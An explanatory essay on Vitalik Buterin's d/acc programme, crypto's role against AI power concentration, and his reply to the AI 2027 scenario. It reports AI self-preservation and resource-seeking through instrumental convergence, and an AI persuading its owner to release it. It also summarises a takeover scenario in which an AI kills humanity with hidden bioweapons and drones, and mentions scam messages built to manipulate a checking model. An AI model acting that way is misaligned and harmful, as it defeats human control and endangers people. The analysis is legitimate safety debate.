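# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and the role of crypto in countering AI power concentration

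## The 2023 argument that AI could concentrate power and that defence protects freedom

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the world's second most valuable blockchain in 2023 (Roberts, 2023, *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*). A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep under common rules, so that no single operator can rewrite it. Since November 2023, Buterin has also promoted d/acc, a programme for handling dangerous technology. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technology that protects people without concentrating power further. His most pressing example of a dangerous technology is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual work. It might escape human control, and whoever did control it might rule everyone else.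 He thinks the programme would make sense even if fears about AI turned out to be unfounded.

Buterin's argument began as a reply to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, that markets and invention form a "techno-capital machine" spiralling upward without end, and that any slowing of AI would cost lives. Similar views were spreading that autumn through effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay of about 10,000 words, Buterin agreed with much of the manifesto, as Roberts noted, including the complaint that fear and overzealous regulation have held back biotech, but he disagreed about AI. A drawing in the essay shows the difference. In the accelerationist view, danger lies behind the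 traveller and a single road leads to a bright castle. In Buterin's view, the danger is still behind, but the road forks and one branch ends somewhere dark.

### How AI differs from earlier technology

Buterin starts out uneasy about arguments for slowing technology. On a chart of life expectancy over the last century, the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward all appear as dips, but the long rise from better food, sanitation and medicine is far larger than any of them. Postponing gains on that scale by even ten years would do enormous harm.

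Technology has done harm too, and Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about what reduced it. London no longer has anything like the Great Smog of 1952, Chinese cities that Buterin visited under heavy smog in 2014 often had clean air by 2020, and the ozone layer has been recovering for decades. Buterin argues that people made these improvements deliberately. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, and decades of concern about the climate led engineers to improve solar panels and governments to fund them. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), a commentary that the researcher Michael Nielsen posted two days after the essay, added that progress sometimes means giving up a technology, such as asbestos or the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. If so, the ozone layer's recovery supports restricting dangerous products more than it supports building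 better technology to counter them.

Buterin sees AI as a new kind of mind, and compares its arrival to humans overtaking monkeys rather than to the invention of the printing press or the aeroplane. He relies on what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the argument that a superintelligent system would have reason to gather resources and protect itself whatever its final goal. Humans both occupy resources and pose a threat to such a system. A hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, whereas a nuclear war or an engineered plague would leave islands of civilization to rebuild from. Buterin calls this a speculative hypothesis that has withstood a decade of scrutiny. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours in early 2024, he put the chance of a terrible outcome at 8 or 9%, slightly down from the year before, partly because AI progress had felt slower to him,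 though its pace since then has removed that reason.

Buterin also objects to a future in which humans survive only as pets. He compares a superintelligent machine under human orders to an adult legally owned by an eight-year-old. The adult would probably talk the child into signing a release. He argues that competition would also erode human control, because societies that let machines decide would outperform those that kept humans in charge. Nielsen found this plausible but argued too quickly, since chess computers have far outplayed people without taking over the world championship. However, the championship has organizers who can exclude machines, and rival states and companies have no one to do this.

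### What used to restrain rulers

Buterin starts his argument about political power with the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Rulers of large, old despotisms could watch only so much, so they had to delegate, and delegates diluted their orders. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle, which he thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI could remove the limit on how much rulers can watch. OpenAI was then serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that the same managerial technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country.

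The comparison shows how far a small staff can reach with software, but it shows less about government, because people choose to use a chatbot and may resist being ruled. Russia offers better evidence. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that police there let a protest run its course, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors days or weeks later. Nielsen, however, was puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about their users than the Stasi knew about East Germans, yet behave much better. The usual explanations, that these companies have no police and that customers can leave, only partly convinced him. Surveillance evidently does not produce tyranny on its own, but it makes tyranny easier for a government already inclined to it.

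Rulers have also needed people to obey them. Buterin writes that individuals who refused or hesitated have prevented nuclear wars and allowed the Berlin Wall to open, and that even Hitler spent years persuading Germans to fight. He fears that a dictator with a robot army could invade another country within hours on a drunken impulse, and that such a regime might last forever if surveillance left its opponents nowhere to regroup. The argument has force because distance, inattention and disobedience have been practical obstacles rather than legal protections, and engineering can remove them.

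### Why easy defence might favour freedom

The offence/defence balance of a technology is how easy it makes attack compared with defence. Buterin's central historical claim is that places where defence is easy tend to develop freer government. Switzerland gives wide powers to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he credits its survival to its mountains and good political strategy. Terrain also protected Zomia, the Asian highlands whose stateless societies the scholar James C. Scott described. The Eurasian steppe lacked such protection, and people there conquered or were conquered. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

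Buterin also favours defence because of his experience with Gitcoin, a funding scheme in the Ethereum community that let people add to a project's grant. When some recipients proved controversial, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a grant too, and many participants hated the idea. He concluded that communities find it much harder to agree on punishing harm than on rewarding good. Protective technology lets them avoid some decisions about punishment. Faster vaccines reduce the need to pursue superspreaders, and secure software reduces the need to invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers.

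Buterin picked his historical cases to illustrate the link between defence and freedom, and others fit it badly. He cited the British Empire to 80,000 Hours as a sea power that valued freedom, but its safe home islands were also the base from which it conquered other peoples. Castles fit even worse, because they were excellent defences that entrenched the lords who could afford them. Buterin conceded this in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), where he asked for defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia rather than that of feudal lords. The cost and ownership of a defence therefore matter as much as its strength. Mountains shelter everyone who lives among them, but a company or a state can keep an AI system to itself. The historical cases make the link between defence and freedom plausible for AI, but they can't show that it will hold.

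### What counts as defence

Buterin sorts defensive technology first by whether it works on atoms or bits. On the large physical scale, he cares less about missile shields than about resilient infrastructure, such as the Starlink satellite service that kept Ukraine online. He notes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. On the small physical scale, the threat is disease. He guessed in the interview that filters or ultraviolet light in ordinary rooms might halve the spread of even a virus that each carrier passes to 18 others.

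Buterin divides digital defence into two kinds, based on whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. He uses "cyber defence" for cases where they would agree, such as when someone empties another person's account. One example of a cyber defence tool is a cryptographic proof that its holder is a citizen of a particular country, without revealing which citizen. "Info defence" covers tools that help people resist deception and manipulation, where reasonable people would disagree about who the attacker is. His favourite is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that displays corrections rated as helpful by users across the political spectrum.

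Nielsen doubted that anyone could apply the label "defensive" reliably. Many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive, a country can kill by withholding a vaccine, and most technologies serve both purposes. He suggested that it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves. Buterin had already granted that the category has blurred edges, as "freedom" does, but he did not think this undermined the principle. In the interview he admitted that when he calls something good on his blog, people in Ethereum change perhaps 10% of what they do and relabel the other 90% as part of his vision. The category works well for an air filter but is much less useful for a general-purpose AI model, which can help an attacker or a defender.

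In *d/acc: one year later* Buterin tightened the definition by removing one part of the name at a time.

- Without "differential defensive", what remains is e/acc with more participants. No single tribe may win at once, but where attack is easy there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who poses as a protector and then stays on top for good.
- Without "decentralized and democratic", the programme becomes safety through control. At the extreme everyone wears a tag that uploads sound and video for machines to monitor. Buterin's objection is that the centre is often the source of the danger. He points to Covid, where research with government funding may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.
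- Without "acceleration", it becomes an attempt to slow progress or shrink the economy. That forgoes large benefits and rewards whoever cheats, though Buterin allows that restraint has worked for a time in some areas, nuclear non-proliferation among them.

### The 2023 paths for superintelligence

None of these tools settles what to do about superintelligence itself, as Buterin acknowledged in the 2023 essay. Some people worried about AI wanted an international consortium to build the most advanced systems on everyone's behalf. Buterin thought a successful consortium would naturally turn into a minimal world government, and he saw no sign that people would trust anyone with that role. OpenAI's board had just tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin saw this as a failed safeguard, in which five unaccountable people acted on secret information until the staff threatened to quit.

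Buterin also ran polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolized by a single group with a ten-year lead. He named a different kind of monopolist each time. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen pointed out an obvious selection effect, since people who follow Buterin tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency and naturally dislike central control. Buterin later told 80,000 Hours that distrust of authority is not peculiar to libertarians, because governments fear one another too and few people would accept a world ruler drawn at random from the major powers. This is a fair point about international politics and partly answers Nielsen's objection, but it doesn't make the polls representative. The results led Buterin to wonder whether the public might prefer an outright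 ban on extremely advanced AI research, together with compulsory open release of whatever remained legal. Such release usually takes the form of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the models.

Opponents of a consortium favoured many competing AIs, so that none could dominate. Buterin sympathized but thought the balance would probably not hold. Ethereum's community had cut the share of its leading software client, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%, but only through deliberate effort, and many ordinary markets drift towards monopoly. Nielsen, who often disagreed with him, agreed here. In the interview, Buterin explained mathematically that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's stays fixed, but if growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases. Suppose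 each system improves at a rate proportional to the square of its current capability, and one starts 10% ahead. When the follower has improved fivefold, the leader is 1.8 times as capable as the follower; when the follower has improved tenfold, the leader is 11 times as capable. The case for a stable balance depends heavily on whether AI progress follows any such curve, which is an empirical question.

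Buterin preferred that people merge gradually with their tools. The first step would be software that lets a person and an AI revise a picture together, instead of the AI producing a finished image from a prompt. Brain-computer interfaces would later shorten each exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might upload their minds. He wanted an open-source movement to lead the work because the devices would read and write thoughts. Nielsen was more pessimistic because he thought the people who make a technology gain control through it. He could in principle change his open-source browser, for example, but like nearly everyone else he uses it as it comes.

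Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, objected more bluntly that nobody builds a faster aeroplane by putting a bird inside it, and that human brains would likewise only slow a machine down. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence includes the social and political skill that humans evolved for, and that developers already train AI on enormous amounts of human writing. He conceded that competition might still eliminate the human part. This is a large concession, because he had used the same competitive pressure to argue that humans could not stay in charge of separate machines, and that pressure also applies to humans merged with machines.

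### Paying for defence, and having it in time

Safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply. The makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, Nielsen observed, and Buterin had not explained how to change the market so that protection is profitable. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the two main criticisms he had heard were about funding and the possibility that AI might arrive too soon for any of this to matter. On funding, he answered that the people who build technology are far from pure profit-seekers and that ideas motivate them directly. He added that many useful pandemic measures would need at most $5 billion of government money. In 2021 he gave away a large, unsolicited gift of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. An Indian relief group turned its share into about $470 million, part of which went to open-source work on airborne disease. The money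 paid for a good deal of research, but windfalls from speculative bubbles are not a dependable way to fund such work.

The deeper difficulty is that people fixed these problems only after the harm had begun. They suffered from smog before anyone cleaned the air, and the ozone layer thinned before governments agreed to protect it. Buterin generalizes from such cases that one version of technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it. But he also holds that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors to build the next version. If humanity gets only one try, his examples still show that deliberate action works, but the defences would have to be in place beforehand because there might be no chance to repair the damage.

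Wiblin put to Buterin a related objection from the cryptographer Wei Dai. Dai argued that AI will speed up research in every direction, and that a single field in which attack beats defence could be enough to destroy civilization. Buterin answered that strength in some fields can make up for weakness in others. Cannons defeated castles, he said, yet it is unclear that warfare as a whole favours the attacker more than it did a thousand years ago. Better computer security would also rule out the disaster scenarios in which an AI hacks its way to power. He was less sure about the transition, since sudden jumps in technology tempt people to risk an attack. His reply holds where the damage in the weak field is limited, but perfectly secure computers would be little help against a pathogen that killed nearly everyone.

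Nielsen used the phrase "recipes for ruin" for the extreme cases, technologies that could wreck civilization and would be trivial to make, and that remain out of reach only because nobody knows how to make them. He considered d/acc very sensible if no such technologies exist, but if some do, he saw no way to govern them except by not discovering them, and d/acc has no method for that. Buterin came closest to an answer when he told Wiblin that some specific sectors might also have to slow down, though he would not assume that they must or that they never would.

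## What blockchains, cryptography and open tools have shown in use

In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, Buterin wrote that much of the programme "goes far beyond typical blockchain topics", and gave biosecurity and brain-computer interfaces as examples. He saw four specific ties between crypto and d/acc. First, he wants other technologies to share crypto's values, such as open access and resistance to censorship. Second, people in crypto adopt new tools early and in groups, so their communities are good places to test them. Third, blockchains and cryptography provide components for finance, voting and private identification. Finally, crypto projects, like everyone else, need secure software and forms of governance that hold up under attack.

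No single computer on Ethereum can freeze anyone's ether, the network's own currency, the way a bank can freeze a customer's account. However, a company that issues a dollar-backed token on Ethereum can often freeze that token. Anyone who breaks into a wallet can take its contents anonymously, so the best evidence that the underlying security works is how much money has not been stolen. Buterin pointed out in 2023 that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars at stake had stayed safe for over a decade, although thieves had taken more than he would like.

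### Proving citizenship without giving a name

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. Suppose a website wants to admit each adult citizen of a country once, without learning who they are. One way to do this takes four steps.

1. The citizen's phone reads the passport chip, which holds a name, a birth date and a nationality, together with the state's digital signature over them.
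2. The phone computes a proof that it holds passport data with a valid signature, that the nationality is the right one, and that the birth date is at least 18 years ago.
3. It also computes a code, N = H(s, w). Here s is a secret that the citizen has registered once against the passport, w identifies the website, and H is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The proof covers this calculation too.
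4. The website checks the proof against the state's public key and turns away any N that it has seen before.

The same person always produces the same N on one website, so a second registration fails. They produce a different N on another website, so the two sites can't match their records. If a designer derives s from the passport data alone, the state can repeat the calculation for every citizen and link each N to a name.

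The website no longer has a list of names that it could sell, leak or give to the police, and the state can no longer see where citizens log in. However, the state still decides who gets a passport, and the website can still exclude whomever it likes. Buterin warned in a June 2025 post on digital identity that a government could force people to disclose their secrets, and that a strict rule of one account per person would make it harder to keep separate identities.

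People already use such proofs on a small scale. Hundreds of residents used an application called Zupass at Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro in 2023, and thousands later used it for tickets to an Ethereum conference. These users were enthusiasts with little to lose if the system failed. In a Singapore talk transcribed in FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), Buterin guessed that only a few of his listeners had used such privacy tools, but he expected most people to use them within two years, perhaps without noticing.

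### Paying for work that nobody owns

Avoiding central control also rules out many ways of making money, because a developer can't easily charge for software that anyone may copy. Gitcoin addressed this with quadratic funding, which sets a project's total at the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Before scaling, a hundred people who give $1 each direct $10,000 to a project, while one person who gives $100 directs $100. The organizers then scale the totals to fit their budget. The formula rewards broad support, but as Buterin admitted in *d/acc*, it also turns funding into a popularity contest. Projects have to campaign, and obscure software that many others depend on gets nothing. The Ethereum-based network Optimism runs another scheme that relies on a smaller group of expert judges, so personal ties to the judges matter more.

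Deep funding is Buterin's attempt to fix both problems. Jurors compare two projects by how much each contributed to a third. If a juror decides that library A contributed three times as much to a wallet as library B, A gets three quarters of the credit. If half of A's value in turn comes from library C, C's share is three eighths. Jurors aren't asked what a project is worth to humanity, because people answer such questions badly. In one experiment, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000.

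A large network has too many links for jurors to judge them all, so each juror answers only a small random sample. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates all the links, and the system combines the models in the proportions that best fit the jurors' answers. This lets jurors think carefully about a few questions and makes them harder to bribe. But a model that learned the jurors' prejudices would score as well as one that learned what the software was worth. The design is a reasonable proposal for an experiment, but Buterin's essay explaining it gave no results to show that money would reach better projects.

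### Community Notes and prediction markets

Community Notes has a much longer record. X's published algorithm predicts how a user will rate a note by adding four numbers: an overall average, how generously the user tends to rate, the note's general helpfulness, and the product of the user's and the note's viewpoint scores. The product accounts for ratings that people give because a note suits their side, so the helpfulness number reflects the support that remains. X normally displays a note only if that number reaches 0.40. A few dozen favorable ratings from both political camps may therefore help a note more than a thousand from one.

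Most notes don't clear this high bar. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never reached the public. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts and compared those that received notes with weighted combinations of similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because most sharing happens before the note arrives. Community Notes also runs without a blockchain, on a platform whose owner can change the rules.

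Several of the largest prediction markets run on blockchains. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The favoured outcome happened in 93% of markets on PredictIt, which had a low cap on bets, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on the blockchain-based Polymarket. These percentages don't rank the exchanges fairly, because an exchange that lists more uncertain questions should be wrong more often. But prices for the same event differed between exchanges, which should not happen if traders use information efficiently.

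Prediction markets can also be manipulated. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and could still detect the effect on prices 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to move. This suggests that prediction markets are most reliable on questions that attract attention. Buterin had complained in 2023 that other questions drew little trading.

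### Concentration inside crypto

Crypto has its own problem with concentrated power. Ethereum relies on people who lock up ether as a deposit, called a stake, and check transactions in proportion to their stake. Anyone with more than a third of the total stake can stop the network from finalizing new records, and anyone with two thirds can finalize records alone. In early 2026 a single company, Bitmine, held over 4.5 million ether, according to Value the Markets' *Ethereum Foundation Sells 5,000 ETH to Bitmine*. It had staked over 3 million of them, about a twelfth of the roughly 36 million then staked. That is well below a third, but Bitmine had started buying only the previous June. Because rewards are proportional to stakes, staking alone doesn't increase a large holder's share relative to other stakers, but it does relative to people who can't afford to lock up their savings.

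Voting has failed more visibly. When Ethereum's community debated in 2016 whether to reverse a large theft, it gauged opinion with Carbonvote, a tool that weighted votes by the amount of ether each voter held. Buterin later acknowledged that a few wealthy holders had dominated the result. In a February 2026 post that LunarCrush reproduced, he wrote that he "strongly" opposed letting people use financial stake to gain an identity for governance. He would allow money into other parts of a system if those parts are accountable to the part that sets its goals. A proof of unique citizenship could support voting by person instead of by coin, but wealthy holders would have to accept the change.

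### Who owns the computers

A more basic objection is that power over advanced AI depends on chips, data centres and the capital to buy them, and a ledger doesn't redistribute any of these. A blockchain can record thousands of people as part-owners of a data centre, but they get a say over what runs there only if the operator or a court respects the record.

Buterin's own experience supports the objection. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he described trying to keep his AI use on machines he controls. An open-weight model with 35 billion parameters produced 90 tokens (pieces of words) per second on a laptop with a high-end Nvidia graphics chip, and 51 on one with an AMD processor. Anything below 50 annoyed him. A model with 122 billion parameters wouldn't run on the Nvidia laptop, and ran at only 18 tokens per second on the other. The smaller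 model could write a working game of Snake at the first attempt, but it failed at an unusual piece of cryptographic code. Buterin tried to correct it, went back to coding by hand, and then gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it on its first try.

He concluded that local AI is good enough for bounded tasks such as transcription and translation, but "far from powerful enough" for much of the work he cares about. He suggested that people who can't afford such a laptop could buy a shared machine with friends. This would protect their privacy, but they would still depend on whichever company had paid to train the model.

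Supporters of decentralized training want to remove that dependence by pooling computers in many places. Training normally requires chips to exchange updates constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary over the ordinary internet. In March 2026, a group working on the blockchain network Bittensor reported the largest such run at that point, Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the standard approximation of six times parameters times tokens, the training took about 5 × 10²³ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 40 times as much compute, and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, about 1,000 times as much.

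The gap may narrow. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, against about fivefold for frontier models. If both rates held, a thousandfold gap would close in five years. But participants still need expensive data-centre chips, so decentralized training spreads control mainly among people who own such hardware. These runs show that a scattered group can train a useful model without a central operator, but they haven't yet given anyone outside the large companies a model that competes with theirs.

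### The 2026 agenda for Ethereum and AI

On 9 February 2026 Buterin replied on X to a suggestion that he "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence). According to the summary in Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, he objected that the phrase means doing something mainly to be the one on top, when someone else would do it two months later anyway. He proposed four other directions.

The most developed proposal is for private access to AI. When a task is too hard for a laptop, Buterin wants users to be able to reach a remote model without revealing their identity. A small local model would remove personal details from the request, and a network of relays would hide the user's internet address. Zero-knowledge payments would let users prove that a request is paid for without linking it to an account or to their earlier requests. To deter abuse, a provider could require a deposit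 that abusive users would forfeit.

The provider still sees the text of the question, so Buterin also wants remote models to run inside secure hardware that encrypts data in use and lets users check which program is running. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working prototype built at Stanford. The researchers had to protect the processor, the AI chip and the whole connection to the user's machine, and they found no ready-made code for this. Buterin warned in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* that attackers break such hardware "all the time". Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data it can't read, would be safer, but for now it's so slow that anyone who could afford to run a model this way could also afford to run it at home. All these measures keep information from AI companies, but the companies still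 set the price, choose what the model will refuse, and can withdraw it.

The second direction is to make Ethereum a payment and dispute layer for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Agents could hire one another, post deposits and build reputations without one company running them all. HODL FM quoted Buterin's reason as "Economies not for the sake of economies, but to enable more decentralized authority". Coinspeaker reported the launch of ERC-8004 on Ethereum. This standard, from the Ethereum Foundation, Google, Coinbase and others, sets out how agents find, review and pay one another. A shared standard makes it easier to change suppliers, but it doesn't determine whether the work was good. Two agents in a dispute still need a judge they both accept.

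Buterin also wants AI to check code and transactions for users. Crypto users have long been told to trust nobody and verify everything, but hardly any of them read the code. A local model could read it for them and explain what a transaction will do before they approve it. For risky actions, he recommends requiring approval from both the human and the model, with perhaps $100 a day exempt. If each misses 5% of scams and their mistakes are unrelated, 0.25% get past both. The benefit shrinks if the same scams fool both, which is likely when a fraudster writes a message to both persuade the person and manipulate the model. When Buterin tested his own system with a scam email, the model refused to send it the first time but only warned him the second time.

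The last direction is to use AI to extend human judgement in markets and governance, where people lack the time to follow every decision. One version would give each member of an online organization a personal AI that votes as that member would. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, published by BeTrueCore, which makes a rival voting system, agrees with Buterin about low turnout and concentrated power but argues that people should cast their own votes, with cryptography to keep them secret. Personal voting agents might well raise turnout, but if most of them ran on two or three companies' models, those companies could tilt many votes at once.

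In March Buterin gave the agenda a broader name, "sanctuary technologies", meaning free and open-source tools that hold up under outside pressure. He wrote on X that Ethereum had played "a very limited role in making people's lives better", as Bankless' *Vitalik* reported, and that it should join an ecosystem of such tools. His examples, none of them a blockchain, were Starlink, locally run AI models, the encrypted messenger Signal, and Community Notes. Blockchain Commons objected that one corporation owns Starlink and could change its mind, and that Signal requires a phone number. Both criticisms are fair, since the list was meant to illustrate independence. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, adopted the idea ten days later in a mandate that also raises the question of whether Ethereum would survive if the foundation disappeared.

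With the new name, Buterin gave Ethereum a more modest aim, which was to lower the stakes of struggles between powerful groups by "preventing the winner from having total victory". This is also his best answer to the objection about computing power. Tools for private payment and communication could help achieve this aim even if a few companies owned all the largest data centres, provided those companies or their governments didn't shut the tools down.

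The tools also need sound cryptography, and AI may undermine it. In October 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, predicted that AI would break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most crypto wallets, within months (Wise, 2026, *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*). Buterin was also worried about newer methods based on mathematical lattices, though he advised people not to rush their money into new wallets (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). By early December US security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). Several of the leading quantum-resistant methods use lattices. Developers can use alternatives for digital signatures that need simpler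 mathematical assumptions, but all practical versions of fully homomorphic encryption, Buterin's long-term hope for private AI, rely on lattices.

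## The reply to AI 2027 and whether defenders can keep up

Codebreaking is one example of a wider threat to d/acc: AI may help attackers more than defenders. In July 2025, Buterin addressed an extreme version of this threat in his reply to AI 2027, a scenario published that April by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario, superhuman AI arrives by 2027. In its "race" ending, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is too worried about China to slow down and wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. A later system, Consensus-1, ends up in control of the world and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, it decides that the remaining humans are in the way. It releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until nearly everyone carries them, and triggers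 them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) set aside the scenario's speed, which most critics disputed, and the question of whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default. He expected superhuman AI to come later than 2027 and thought longer timelines would strengthen his arguments. He objected that in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely change. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, even in the version where everyone dies. Buterin asked what would happen if both sides had such technology.

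### Stopping an engineered plague

Buterin would combine several protections against airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light would clean shared air. Sensors would tell people within hours that they were infected, so they could stay home. Other sensors would look for new viruses, which PCR tests can't find because the tests amplify only known genetic sequences. New treatments would strengthen the immune system against infections in general. He guessed that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, early warning by a factor of 3 and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied, these give an 18-fold cut, and he put the likely range at 10- to 20-fold, if not more.

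He wrote that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. By the usual estimate, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and an outbreak shrinks only when that number falls below 1. An 18-fold cut would lower it to about 0.7 to 1.0, so measles would die out or, at worst, hold steady. A tenfold cut, the low end of his range, would lower it to only 1.2 to 1.8, and measles could still spread. Vaccination could then bring the number below 1 for measles, but nobody would have immunity to a newly engineered virus.

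The factors are Buterin's estimates, and in early 2024 he had guessed that cleaner air might only halve transmission. Multiplying them also assumes that each measure removes the same share of the remaining infections regardless of the others. Suppose that 80% of infections happen in public places and 20% at home, and that clean air and early warning both work only in public. Clean air alone would have to cut public infections from 80% to 5% of the original total to achieve a fourfold reduction overall. Early warning alone would have to cut them to about 13% to achieve a threefold reduction. Together they would leave less than 1% in public but still 20% at home, so the total would fall less than fivefold rather than 12-fold.

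People would also have to install all this in time. Buterin accepted that governments in 2025 were too slow, but argued that if the strongest AI could turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could put lamps and filters in buildings. He admitted that his measures did not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules), though he doubted that either could kill everyone at once. He did not promise that humans would win, but he thought a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. This depends on how much the attacker would lose by failing, and an AI confident of winning the war that followed a failed attack might accept the risk.

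Buterin named three preconditions for these defences to protect more than a small group of hobbyists:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
2. Consensus-1 cannot immediately hack and disable the defences of every other country or city.
3. Consensus-1 does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

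He thought the first was uncertain, since governments might all come to depend on one contractor, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, or might choose locally developed and open-source technology. He focused mostly on the other two because pessimists usually treat them as hopeless.

### Whether developers can win the race for bugs

Buterin expects defence to win in the end, though many security professionals believe that software will always have holes and that defenders can only patch them as they turn up. An attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find plenty to exploit, but if such tools were openly available, developers would use them to find and remove bugs before every release. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Schneier likewise considers AI bug-finding more valuable to defenders, because once a flaw is patched, attackers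 can never use it again. Developers could also use formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input.

Buterin's evidence in 2025 was thin. He extrapolated a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code from a survey that an AI research tool had compiled for him, but he relied more on the scenario's own assumptions. If 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed could not write secure code, he argued, then superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario suggests. This is a good argument that secure code is possible in such a world, but in the scenario's race ending those copies work for the attacker.

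Since then, AI agents have begun to write such proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each step. According to *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (Hirai, 2026), formal verification of software was cheaper than ever by April 2026. This makes it more plausible that developers could afford to verify critical software.

A verified program can still fail if its specification leaves out something important. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* separates failures in which the computer did not do what it should from those in which people were wrong about what it should do. A proof rules out only the first kind. Hirai recommended programming languages that can be described in a few pages, so that anyone interested can compare the formal definitions with what they know. In May 2026, Buterin called AI-assisted verification one of the most important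 tools in cybersecurity, according to *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026). He also accepts its limits. Yellow's *Buterin Warns AI Exploits May Force Crypto Into A Math-Proof Era* reported that he wants small, isolated "secure cores" that developers verify heavily, while less critical programs run with few permissions.

Attackers have been quick to adopt AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software designed for authorized security tests, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Defenders were also finding and fixing flaws faster. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive,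 said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In December the agency warned of a further jump in attackers' abilities (NCSC, 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*).

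These reports fit Buterin's expectation of a dangerous transition, but they can't confirm that a safe period will follow. Developers' patches protect only the organizations that install them, and hospitals or water companies with old equipment may take years to do so. Buterin also wants capable tools to be openly available so that defenders can keep up, but the NCSC partly blames open models for making attacks cheap.

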